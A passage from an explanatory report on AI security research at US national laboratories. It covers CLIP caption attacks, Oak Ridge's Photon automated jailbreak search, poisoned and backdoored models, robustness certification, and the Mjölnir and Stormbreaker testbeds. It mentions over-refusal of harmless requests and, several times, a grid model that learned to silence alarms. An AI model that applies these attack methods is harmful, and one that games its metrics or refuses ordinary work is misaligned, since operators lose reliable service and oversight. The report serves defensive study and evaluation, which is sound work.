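where *λ₁* and *λ₂* set how much weight to give to removing the dog and to keeping the bench. A second version of the attack uses whole sentences. It pushes the picture away from its original caption and toward one that leaves out the dog.

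The researchers hand-picked 50 images, each with two main objects, from a public collection. They altered the images using CLIP and gave them to CLIP-Cap, a captioning program that contains CLIP's vision component. An attack succeeded if the caption left out the target object but still mentioned the other one. The figures below are for the version that uses single words.

| Method | Target left out | Other object kept | Both |
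|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38% | 98% | 36% |
| PGD, aiming only to remove the target | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| PGD, aiming only to keep the other object | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| PGD, aiming at both | 94% | 100% | 94% |

Repeated steps made a big difference, as expected for a network whose gradient changes from place to place. FGSM also left more visible traces, because it always makes the largest change allowed. The full-sentence version succeeded somewhat less often, at 90 percent, but its captions read better than those from the single-word version, which often had bad grammar that could reveal the attack.

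The 94 percent success rate represents 47 successes out of only 50 images. The images were simple, and the researchers reported results for the best settings they found for each method, which makes every method look better. More importantly, the captioning program shared a vision component with the model under attack, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacks would work on a program with a different one. The case is still realistic, because developers of larger models often use CLIP's vision component, whose design and weights are public, without changing it.

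### Photon: letting an algorithm choose the attack

Oak Ridge's Photon framework uses a search algorithm to choose the settings of an attack. The trade journalist Jamison (2026) reported on the new tool on 25 March 2026 in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*. According to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, Photon starts with a catalog of attacks from the scientific literature and tries them on a target model. It refines the attacks that work while it continues to look for other weaknesses, and it stops when it can't make the model perform any worse. The model may still have weaknesses that the search didn't find.

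The search method comes from DeepHyper, a program for tuning neural networks. Developers have to choose some of a network's settings before training it, such as the number of neurons in each layer and the size of the training steps. DeepHyper tries different combinations to find the one that gives the most accurate network. In Photon, the settings describe an attack, and the best combination is the one that does the most damage. The method carries over easily because the algorithm needs only the settings it tried and their scores.

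Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, explain how DeepHyper decides what to try next. Each trial is expensive, so the program builds a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of settings nobody has tried. For settings *x*, the prediction consists of an expected score *μ(x)* and an uncertainty *σ(x)*. DeepHyper samples a large number of untried combinations and picks the one with the highest value of

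*μ(x) + κ · σ(x)*

The number *κ* sets the balance between refining attacks that already work and trying new kinds. For example, suppose attack A resembles earlier attacks that worked about 30 percent of the time, so its expected score is 0.30 and its uncertainty is 0.02. Attack B is unlike anything tried so far, with an expected score of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.10. If *κ* is 0.5, A gets 0.31 and B gets 0.25, so the program refines A. If *κ* is 1.96, a common value, A gets 0.34 and B gets 0.40, so the program tries B.

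Keeping all the processors busy is the hard part on a supercomputer. Usually, one manager program chooses the settings and many workers test them. Egelé and colleagues tried this arrangement with 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs), each training networks to predict how pairs of drugs affect the growth of cancer cells. The manager began to fall behind after ten minutes, and the GPUs ended up spending less than a quarter of their time on useful work.

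The solution was to remove the manager. Each worker runs its own search, writes its results to a shared store and reads the other workers' results, without waiting for them to finish. Each starts with a random value of *κ*, so some search widely while others stay close to the best result so far. Every worker's *κ* then shrinks for a while and jumps back up, which keeps the whole group from exploring indefinitely. In the same test, the workers completed 29,222 trials without a manager and 6,055 with one.

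If one of Photon's attack programs finds an effective jailbreak, the others can start from it in their next trial.

### What Photon's figures show

ORNL gives three figures for Photon's performance on the Frontier supercomputer: 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, 1,920 GPUs, and more than 95 percent utilization (the share of time the processors spend working). ORNL doesn't say whether all three come from the same run. If they do, each GPU handled about 31 prompts an hour.

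One can't tell whether 60,000 trials an hour is fast or slow for a machine of this kind without knowing the size of the target model, because a large language model may need several GPUs at once. If each copy of the model used eight GPUs, there would be 240 copies, and each would get a prompt about every 14 seconds. A trial may also involve writing the prompt and judging the reply.

The laboratory says human red teams could take years to accomplish results similar to Photon's. That is about right for one person sending 60,000 prompts, which would take 625 eight-hour days at five minutes each. But a skilled tester wouldn't need to send that many, because she can usually tell from a few replies which approach is promising, so it would be fairer to compare Photon with another program.

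The Photon announcement's figures for GPUs and utilization also closely match those in an earlier paper. In 2022 Egelé and colleagues reported, in very similar wording, utilization "above 95%" on 1,920 GPUs for DeepHyper itself. They used Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory, not Frontier. Polaris offered its users 480 machines with four GPUs each, which explains the total of 1,920. Frontier is much larger, so there is no obvious reason for a test there to use the same number. Photon's developers may have repeated the older test to compare the two, and Jack Hutchins, an engineer on the project, does discuss the 95 percent figure as something Photon achieved. The announcement may also have taken both numbers from the earlier paper.

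Even if the utilization figure is right, it measures how busy the processors were, not whether they found anything. A GPU that spends an hour on useless prompts counts as fully used. In their own work, Egelé and colleagues counted completed trials as well as measuring utilization, because a search can keep utilization high by choosing trials that take longer.

ORNL doesn't say which models it tested, how Photon decides that a jailbreak has worked or, most importantly, how often the jailbreaks worked. Judging success is difficult because a model can appear to comply with a forbidden request but give a vague or wrong answer. An automatic judge that counts such answers as successes will overstate the success rate, and a search that learns from the judge's scores will get better at producing these answers.

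There is also no comparison between Photon and a simpler search. The DeepHyper paper suggests that random search, which picks settings blindly, may do nearly as well as a more complex method when there is enough computing power, and Frontier has more than almost any other machine. Egelé and colleagues measured the error of the best network that each method found. On 40 GPUs, random search did far worse than DeepHyper's decentralized method, with an error of 0.185 against 0.085. On 1,920 GPUs, the gap shrank to 0.096 against 0.079, and random search did slightly better than the version of DeepHyper with a manager. They ran each test only once, however, and called the results on quality inconclusive. A useful test would check whether Photon finds more jailbreaks than a program that picks from the same catalog at random.

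The laboratory says that Photon offers a path to rapid repairs, but it describes no actual repairs. Olivera Kotevska, an Oak Ridge researcher not named in the Photon announcement, has worked with co-authors on one kind of defense, a method for spotting jailbreak prompts. The Department of Energy's *SelfGrader* (2026) summarizes it. The method uses the numerical scores that a language model assigns to possible next words to grade a prompt twice, once for how malicious it is and once for how harmless it is. Running Photon against a model with such a filter would be an obvious experiment.

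### Detecting images made by AI

CAISER has also worked on the use of AI to deceive people. In *AI-generated Image Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of detecting AI-generated images. They named their benchmark ImageDetectBench. Five of the seven researchers were at Duke University, and two, Sadovnik and Arka Daw, were at Oak Ridge.

 

Passive detectors look for traces that image generators leave by accident, while watermark detectors look for a hidden signal added deliberately. To compare them, the researchers collected four sets of 22,000 images, half of them real. They made the other half by giving an image generator the captions of the real images, so that a detector couldn't tell the two halves apart by subject alone.

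On unaltered images, the watermark detectors were right at least 99 percent of the time. The best passive detector averaged 96.5 percent on images like the ones it had trained on. When the researchers trained passive detectors on one set of images and tested them on another, average accuracy was 29 percent lower. One fell from 99 percent to 58 percent, not much better than guessing. This is a serious weakness because new image generators appear all the time.

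The watermark detectors also did better against deliberate attacks, including PGD. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend watermarks wherever both watermarking and passive detection are possible. But a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks, and then only passive detectors are useful.

### Small models and borrowed models

CAISER's work on TinyML examines whether shrinking a model makes it easier to fool. In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) tested three ways to shrink a model. Quantization stores each number in the model less precisely, pruning removes connections that contribute little, and clustering makes groups of connections share the same value. They attacked the shrunken models with images altered using FGSM and PGD, and also used altered images in training, which is a common defense.

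Shrinking generally made the models less robust, but combining methods reduced robustness no more than using one alone. Some methods may even help against very small changes to the input. An engineer who has to fit a model onto a tiny chip may therefore be able to add a second method without losing more robustness.

Models that people download and trust pose a different danger. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025), an Oak Ridge report, is about programs that sharpen blurry images, such as satellite pictures. The researchers trained a sharpening model to produce images that look good to a person but cause a second model to misclassify them. After training, they needed no access to the blurry images or the correct labels. An analyst who downloaded such a program could inspect its output and find nothing wrong. A similar worry about borrowed medical models led Begoli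 to start the center.

Some of the staff's research examines errors that occur without an attacker. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested systems that answer questions using passages they look up in documents. Systems built on closed commercial models gave more correct answers and invented fewer facts than open-source ones, especially when a question required several documents or both text and images. An agency that prefers open models for security reasons may have to accept more of these errors.

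### The cyber range

Oak Ridge ran its largest published tests on its Cybersecurity Operations Research Range (CORR), which is older than CAISER. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes CORR as a network of servers that staff can isolate from the internet and the rest of the laboratory. Staff can release real malware there, record everything that happens and repeat the experiment exactly with another product.

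The US Navy commissioned a series of competitions for security products that use AI. The first tested malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them harmless. The researchers matched the mix of file types to that on real business computers. They also included 1,000 new pieces of malware, which a detector would miss if it could only recognize malware it had seen before.

Each file got a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. The detector first had a minute or so to examine the file without opening it. If it raised no alarm, the range ran the file, and the detector had another minute to detect suspicious behavior. The range then wiped the machine before the next test. At just under five minutes a file, testing 100,000 files one after another would take most of a year. With about 2,000 virtual machines running at once, the team needed about 16 hours per product, much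 of it for setup.

Besides accuracy, the scoring used a mathematical model to estimate what each product would cost the Navy, including its price, the computing power it used and the staff time that false alarms would waste. Nichols and colleagues report enormous gaps in what the detectors could do. The results paper, *AI ATAC 1* (2023), covers eight detectors from prominent vendors, while the most recent comparable study had tested four on about 3,500 files.

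The second competition tested products that look for intruders on a network. It was harder to design because a learning system may learn accidental clues. If the machines under attack behaved differently from the others, a product could learn to recognize those machines and appear to detect attacks. The researchers therefore created about 400 machines that sent mail, visited websites and logged in and out like real users, and mixed their traffic with real traffic from a network used by more than 1,000 people. They sent their own measurements over separate connections so the products couldn't detect them.

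Both competitions tested how well AI works as a security tool more than how secure the AI itself is, although the second did vary how stealthy the attacks were. The team has also used the range for research on adversarial machine learning. Oak Ridge National Laboratory now lists the range as a CAISER facility where the center's researchers evaluate cyber defenses that use AI.

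## How does Lawrence Livermore test whether models are safe and robust?

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes many of its AI applications as "high regret" because a bad decision could endanger people or cost a great deal of money. Its researchers have mostly run large experiments on models and published the results, including some on failures that no attacker causes. In 2026 the laboratory added two testbeds, controlled environments where electric utilities and their suppliers can test models.

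Much of the research comes from the team of Bhavya Kailkhura, the Data Science Institute's lead for Safe and Responsible AI. According to an undated issue of LLNL's *CASC Newsletter*, the team tests models before deployment, tries to design models whose safety it can prove, and develops ways to monitor models in use.

### Scoring language models for trustworthiness

Kailkhura contributed to *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Lehigh University that tested 16 language models on more than 30 public datasets. The models included ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

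The researchers reviewed more than 600 papers, according to LLNL, and settled on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. They built tests for six of them.

| Dimension | What a trustworthy model does |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Gives facts, admits its limits and doesn't invent things |
| Safety | Resists manipulation and misuse, such as a request for the ingredients of a bomb |
| Fairness | Avoids discriminatory answers, such as ones based on stereotypes |
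| Robustness | Copes with unusual or unexpected input |
| Privacy | Keeps sensitive information from its training data to itself |
| Machine ethics | Recognizes right and wrong, for example when a question implies harm to someone |

The other two dimensions are accountability, which means giving the origin of an answer, and transparency, which means explaining the steps that led to it. Both are hard to measure in such large and complex models.

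Most models refused to give out private information when their instructions included a privacy policy. They did worse at identifying stereotypes, where even the best model was correct only 65 percent of the time. Companies' closed models generally scored higher than open ones, although a few open models came close. LLNL concluded that none of the 16 models was truly trustworthy by these benchmarks.

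Some models also refused harmless requests. For example, a cautious model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because the question contains the word "kill." Such refusals can make a model look safer than it is, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests. A good test therefore also needs harmless requests that look dangerous.

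In a related study, Kailkhura, James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues from several universities tested how compression, which can make a language model much faster, affects its trustworthiness. They applied five compression techniques to leading models. Quantization generally did less harm than pruning, and on some tasks models that stored each number in 4 bits did better than those that used 3 or 8.

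Oak Ridge found that compressing a model generally made it easier to fool. Livermore's results were more mixed. Moderate compression sometimes improved a model's scores, but a compressed model could do well on ethics and fairness and badly on privacy. Someone who tested only one of these could easily choose the wrong compression technique.

### Why larger models don't stop evasion attacks

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. The best image classifiers label nearly all of its unaltered test images correctly. But when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, the best defended models before 2024 labeled only about 71 percent correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why this simple, well-studied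 problem remained unsolved and whether larger models and more data would solve it.

They used adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In symbols, they look for the model parameters *θ* that give

*min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]*

where *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *L* measures the model's error. The attacker chooses the change *δ* that makes the error as large as possible, within the limit of 8 brightness steps. The defender then adjusts *θ* to make that worst error as small as possible, on average, over all the images. Bartoldson and colleagues found *δ* with ten steps of PGD, the attack used in the Lantern demonstrations. These extra steps make each round of training about nine times as expensive.

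The team then worked out a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the error falls as researchers spend more on training:

*L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E*

Here *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but *E* does not. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the researchers used image generators to make millions more. They let *B* and *E* depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones.

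To find the constants, the researchers trained models of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of synthetic images left out of the calculation, which is good evidence that it holds beyond the data used to fit it.

According to the formula, the previous leading model was too large and was trained on too few images. With the same computing budget, a model less than a third the size did about one percentage point better. A larger training run then set a new record of 73.71 percent. The code is public, so other researchers can check the work.

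Accuracy was forecast to level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips then available.

To understand the 90 percent ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 altered images that had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The three people got about 64 percent right on average. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model did, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling.

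Many of the images no longer matched their labels because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like something else, such as a dog instead of a horse. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, and in 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rose to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people rose to 96.46 percent.

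The human study is weak evidence on its own because it tested only three people, all members of the research team, and discarding images that people got wrong is bound to raise the human score. Still, a model shouldn't be marked wrong for calling something a dog after the attack has made it look like one.

In LLNL's account of the study, Bartoldson gives the example of an attacker who coaxes a language model into revealing information that would help him make a weapon. CIFAR-10 can't measure that risk, since a jailbreak can change the whole text of a request and has no limit like 8 brightness steps. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) studies how scale affects robustness in language models, and cites the Livermore study as evidence that the robustness of image models grows too slowly with scale for scaling alone to be a full solution.

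### Proving that small changes can't fool a model

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so Kailkhura's team also works on certified robustness. This means proving mathematically that no input change below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

The two-pixel classifier used earlier to explain PGD is an easy case. Its score was *s = 3a − 2b − 0.58*, which came to 0.12 for the original image, and its answer changes only if *s* falls below zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most *ε* can lower *s* by at most 3*ε* + 2*ε*, or 5*ε*. The answer can't change as long as 5*ε* is less than 0.12, so no attack with *ε* below 0.024 can work. The attack in the example succeeded because its limit was 0.03.

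One way to get a proof for a real network, which has many layers, is to calculate the range of values each layer could produce, given the range from the layer before. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess grows from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. The team's work on such guarantees won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition three years in a row, and LLNL reports that the researchers were extending it to much larger models.

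A certificate for small pixel changes gives no protection against a large sticker. The certificates also depend on training data that hasn't been tampered with. In earlier work with Tulane University and IBM Research, Kailkhura and colleagues found that an attacker could severely weaken the certificates by poisoning the data in ways a person wouldn't notice, as reported in Datanami's *LLNL Researcher’s Conference Papers Highlight Importance of Data Security to Machine Learning*.

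### Predicting a model's mistakes

Other Livermore researchers have studied errors that occur without an attacker. In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) developed a way to predict when a regression model, which outputs a number instead of a category, is likely to be badly wrong. They presented it in 2024 at the same machine learning conference as the CIFAR-10 study.

Researchers often use a model's uncertainty as a warning sign, but a model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong, especially about cases unlike its training data. PAGER adds a second warning sign, called nonconformity, and calculates both with the same model.

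Suppose a model predicts the strength of a metal part from its printing temperature. For a new part printed at 230 degrees, an ordinary model would receive only that temperature. PAGER uses a model that receives a training example, called an anchor, and the difference between the anchor and the new part. The model would receive "200, plus 30" if the anchor was printed at 200 degrees, or "220, plus 10" if it was printed at 220. If its predictions of the new part's strength differ a lot between anchors, its uncertainty is high.

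To measure nonconformity, PAGER swaps the two parts. The model now receives "230, minus 30" and predicts the strength of the part printed at 200 degrees, which the researchers already know. If the true strength is 50 and the model predicts 71, the error is 21. The nonconformity score is the largest such error over a sample of perhaps 100 training examples. Researchers can compute it before they know the new part's strength.

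PAGER then sorts the new cases by both scores:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate nonconformity | High nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar to training data; small error expected | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

In the published tests, "low" means the bottom quarter of cases and "high" the top quarter. These thresholds are relative, so some cases will look risky even if the model does well on all of them. Users can set other thresholds, but they still have to decide how large an error they can accept.

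Thiagarajan and colleagues report that PAGER reduced both missed failures and false alarms by more than 50 percent compared with existing methods, but their detailed results are less consistent. In one set of tests, they removed a middle range of values from the training data, so the model had to fill the gap. PAGER more than halved missed failures on four of the nine datasets compared with the better of two rival methods, but did slightly worse on one. It did especially well on data for controlling the ailerons of an F-16 fighter, where about 1 percent of the cases it rated as safe or low risk had large errors, compared with 11 percent for the better rival.

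The simpler version of PAGER took about 1.6 seconds to check 1,000 cases, while the competing methods took 18 and 30 seconds. A more elaborate version took 41 seconds but was better at separating moderate from high risk.

Livermore scientists have begun to use PAGER in large physics simulations, according to LLNL. A fast AI model replaces part of a slow calculation, and PAGER checks the model's predictions as the simulation runs. When PAGER flags a likely failure, the program uses the original physics code for that step. This works well because a slower but more reliable method is available, which isn't always the case when someone needs a model's advice quickly.

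### The 2024 workshop and newer research

Livermore and the University of California held a joint workshop on AI safety in spring 2024 at the University of California Livermore Collaboration Center (UCLCC). UCLCC described it in *University of California/LLNL joint workshop sparks crucial dialogue on AI safety* (2 May 2024). The participants included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Both have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, a concern closer to misalignment than to evasion attacks.

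The workshop was meant to align strategies for making AI safe. The summary in UCLCC's *News and Events* doesn't mention any specific proposals. The clearest sign of a follow-up is a report in the laboratory's newsletter that Kailkhura's team was working with Bengio and other experts on theory and practical tools for safe, secure AI. The newsletter doesn't link this collaboration to the workshop, and the collaboration may have begun earlier.

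By 2025 some of the team's research had moved from measuring language models to training them to be safer. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) covers reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, often complied with harmful requests. Most of the eight researchers were at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and two, Bartoldson and Kailkhura, were at Livermore.

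The researchers wanted a small set of very good training examples. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers wrote a safety policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

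GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

They used these examples to train five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Safety scores rose by an average of about 40 percentage points, while scores on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks fell by an average of 1.1 percent. On a test with jailbreaks, one model with 7 billion parameters gave safe responses 87.6 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

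These are large gains for so little training, but the four safety tests reward refusals. On their own, they can't show whether a model has also started to refuse harmless requests, which was one of the problems in TrustLLM. An AI model judged whether each response was safe, so some of its mistakes will have affected the scores.

Wang and colleagues call this work "safety alignment," and LLNL's *Bhavya Kailkhura profile* lists alignment among his interests. However, the training deals with malicious users who request something harmful. It wouldn't fix the grid model that learned to keep alarms quiet, because no one asked that model for anything harmful. Kailkhura also contributed to *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), which presents a defense against jailbreaks.

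The laboratory has also begun to use AI agents in its own research. It describes agents that build, run and repair programs on supercomputers while human experts check important decisions. An agent's success depends on its tools and environment as well as its model, so a single score for the model is less informative than one for an image classifier.

### Mjölnir: testing energy models against attack

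The Mjölnir AI Testbed lets energy companies test AI models for grid management, planning and other operations. Livermore launched it in April 2026 with the Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). It is named after Thor's hammer, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

Users upload a model and run various attacks on it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and how likely it is to expose sensitive data. They also indicate how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in.

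Researchers can compare models by running the same tests on each. Suppose a utility wants to forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. Model A is usually off by 2 percent and model B by 3 percent. But if an attacker slightly alters the temperature readings, A might be off by 15 percent and B by only 5. The utility might then prefer B, or keep A and protect its thermometers.

The comparison covers only the attacks in the testbed, which the department's announcement doesn't name. A vendor who knew them could train a model to resist those attacks, which would improve its score without making it equally safe against others.

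### Stormbreaker: changing the setup and finding the limit

Livermore and CESER announced a second testbed, Stormbreaker, in July 2026. It builds on Mjölnir but tests language models and agents for power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that conventional benchmarks miss too much because they give different models the same fixed tasks. An agent's performance also depends on its instructions, the user's prompts, its tools and the system it works in.

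Stormbreaker has two main methods. In **configuration transfer**, the tester changes one or more parts of the setup, keeps the rest the same and measures the effect. In **limit discovery**, the tester makes a task harder and harder until the model fails.

In an invented example, a utility is considering an agent to help its control room after storms. When a damaged line cuts off power, the agent reads the alarms, works out where the damage is and proposes which switches to open and close. A good plan restores power to as many customers as possible without overloading another line. The agent can use a calculator that predicts how power will flow after each change. For each setup, the testers simulate 40 storms and count the good plans.

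| Setup | Good plans out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original setup, with model A | 34 |
| Model B in place of model A | 35 |
| Shorter instructions | 33 |
| No power-flow calculator | 19 |
| A neighboring utility's network | 22 |

This is configuration transfer. A conventional benchmark would produce only the first two rows, and the utility might conclude that either model was ready to use. The other rows show that the agent depends heavily on its calculator, so the utility has to protect it. They also show that the agent's success on one network may not carry over to another, so the neighboring utility can't rely on someone else's test.

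Testing every combination would take much longer. Three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and six networks make 360 setups. At 40 simulated storms per setup, that would be 14,400 storms.

For limit discovery, the testers return to the original setup and increase the number of damaged lines.

| Damaged lines | Good plans out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 11 |
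| 5 | 2 |

The agent's performance drops sharply at four damaged lines. The utility might let it make suggestions when one or two lines are down and leave worse storms to its engineers. The testers could also keep one damaged line and falsify more and more sensor readings to see how much tampering the agent can withstand. They should repeat the test without the calculator, since the agent might then fail much sooner.

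The results depend on how the testers define a good plan. If they count alarms, an agent that has learned only to keep alarms from going off will score very well. To detect this, they would have to check the temperature of the simulated lines.

Stormbreaker can also test how useful an agent would be to someone attacking or defending a network. For instance, testers could measure an agent's hacking skill, rather than its own security, by adding defenses to a simulated substation until the agent could no longer break in.

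The Energy Department's announcements of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker include no test results, such as how often models fail or which attacks work best. Utilities may prefer to keep such results private, because a list of successful attacks on a grid model would help attackers. The department could still publish average results without naming the models or describing the attacks in detail.

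## How do Sandia and Pacific Northwest judge whether an AI system can be trusted?

Sandia National Laboratories has mostly studied trust in AI from the user's side. An analyst can repeat a model's mistakes by relying on it too heavily or lose its benefit by relying on it too little, so Sandia's researchers have looked for ways to grade the evidence behind a model. They have also studied attacks on machine learning for more than a decade and, more recently, built AI tools to defend the power grid. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) groups accidents and attacks into one field, AI assurance.

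### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorecard for AI systems, the TCMM. Seven of the nine researchers were at Sandia and two at Los Alamos. They distinguish a user's trust from a system's trustworthiness. Trust is well calibrated when the user relies on the system exactly as much as its trustworthiness warrants.

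An assessor first names the user and the exact job the system will do, called the target task. The same chatbot could be good enough for a curious student learning nuclear physics but unsuitable for an analyst who checks whether a country is keeping its nonproliferation promises. The assessor then scores five dimensions from level 1 to level 4. Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps the user decide how far to trust the system.

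| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Test results for a similar task | Test results for the target task, with some estimate of uncertainty | Results for every relevant aspect of the task, including how well user and system do together |
| Bias and robustness | Main sources of bias identified; at least one measurement of bias and one of robustness | Several measurements of each; user knows when not to use the system | Measurements of all known relevant kinds, with the error that bias causes |
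| Transparency | User has a rough idea of how the system reaches its answers | User's idea is approximately right | User's idea is accurate, and the reasons for outputs are clear |
| Safety and security | Some guardrails against misuse; protections the user can't check | Strong guardrails and red teaming; confidential inputs; known training data | Protection against even sophisticated misuse and all known security threats |
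| Usability | Basic interface, with training or documentation | Interface improved after user testing | Interface adapts to the individual user |

A system earns a level only if it meets every criterion for that level, but the assessor, who should be an expert familiar with the system, can note any criteria it meets at higher levels. Steinmetz and colleagues call level 4 aspirational for most systems and think a lower level will often be the right target.

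A high score for performance means that people understand how well the system performs, not that it performs well. A model that gets 60 percent of its answers right could reach level 4 if researchers had measured its errors thoroughly, while an excellent model that nobody had tested would stay at level 1. This is sensible because users can allow for errors they know about, but someone who only glances at the chart could easily think a high score means the system works well.

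### Ratings for ChatGPT and an earthquake model

Steinmetz and colleagues rated two systems as examples. The first was ChatGPT, using GPT-4-Turbo, a model now several generations old, without web access. In their scenario, a hypothetical analyst reads reports of site visits to judge whether a country is following nonproliferation agreements, and asks ChatGPT questions about nuclear science while reading.

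The second system was a group of models based on PhaseNet, a neural network that marks when seismic waves arrive in a recording. An earthquake or explosion produces a fast primary wave and a slower secondary wave, and analysts need both arrival times to locate the event and identify its cause. The target task was to find these times for events in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
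| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT got a 2 for performance because researchers had tested it on general science questions but not on nuclear science. NuclearQA, a suitable test of 100 questions, already existed. ChatGPT scored lower for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private and this version couldn't cite sources. ChatGPT will explain an answer when asked, but the explanation may not match how it produced the answer.

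For safety and security, ChatGPT met some level 3 criteria because OpenAI had red-teamed it and given it advanced guardrails. It stayed at level 2 partly because the analyst's questions would go to an outside company, and a question about a particular kind of centrifuge could reveal what she was investigating.

PhaseNet did better on performance because researchers had tested it on the actual task. They also ran several models together and used the disagreement among them to estimate uncertainty. Its robustness score stayed at 1 because nobody had measured robustness, even though the researchers had identified some sources of bias. Its public training data met a level 3 criterion for safety and security, but the model had no guardrails and its developers had not considered security.

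Some of the evidence for ChatGPT's scores is weak. The chart cites ChatGPT's rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but lists that rank as 50th under performance and 7th under bias and robustness without explaining the difference. The analyst couldn't learn from either rank how often ChatGPT gets nuclear science wrong.

### What a rating can show

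The scores are most useful for showing what evidence is missing. PhaseNet's scores could show its developers that they should measure how noise affects the model, and that a little work with an existing interface would raise its usability to level 2. Adding up the scores, which Steinmetz and colleagues don't do, would be misleading, because ChatGPT would total 10 and PhaseNet 8, although there was much better evidence that PhaseNet could do its job.

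How much each score matters also depends on the user. A seismologist who studies earthquakes may not care that PhaseNet has a security score of 1, but one looking for secret nuclear tests would worry about it, since a country that had carried out a test would have a reason to tamper with the data.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. They report that the TCMM has been very useful in conversations about trust, but they don't test whether two experts would give a system the same scores, or whether the scores change how people use it. Researchers could test the second question by giving the scores to half of a group of analysts, letting everyone use the same model, and counting how many wrong answers each half accepted.

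The choice of dimensions is based more on earlier theories than on experiments. The researchers compared their dimensions with the factors in a dozen earlier models of trust. Reliability and transparency each appeared in seven, security in four and safety in three. These counts reflect what specialists consider important, which may differ from what makes people trust a machine. One of the earlier models came from Sandia. In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, Speed and Stracuzzi (2020) found no agreed theory of what influences trust, because computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists seldom cited one another's research.

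### Would the scorecard detect misalignment?

An early version of the scorecard, in Steinmetz's *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, had a security row covering vulnerability, integrity and confidentiality. The 2025 version combines security (preventing harm to the system) with safety (preventing harm from it).

Misalignment could count as a safety problem under that definition. Steinmetz and colleagues mention "negative side effects," meaning damage an AI system does while pursuing the goal it was given. One kind of guardrail they list is training a model to give safe answers, which they call alignment. But the criteria for each level cover misuse, attacks, confidentiality and training data. The grid model that learned to keep alarms quiet could meet all of them, since nobody was misusing or tampering with it.

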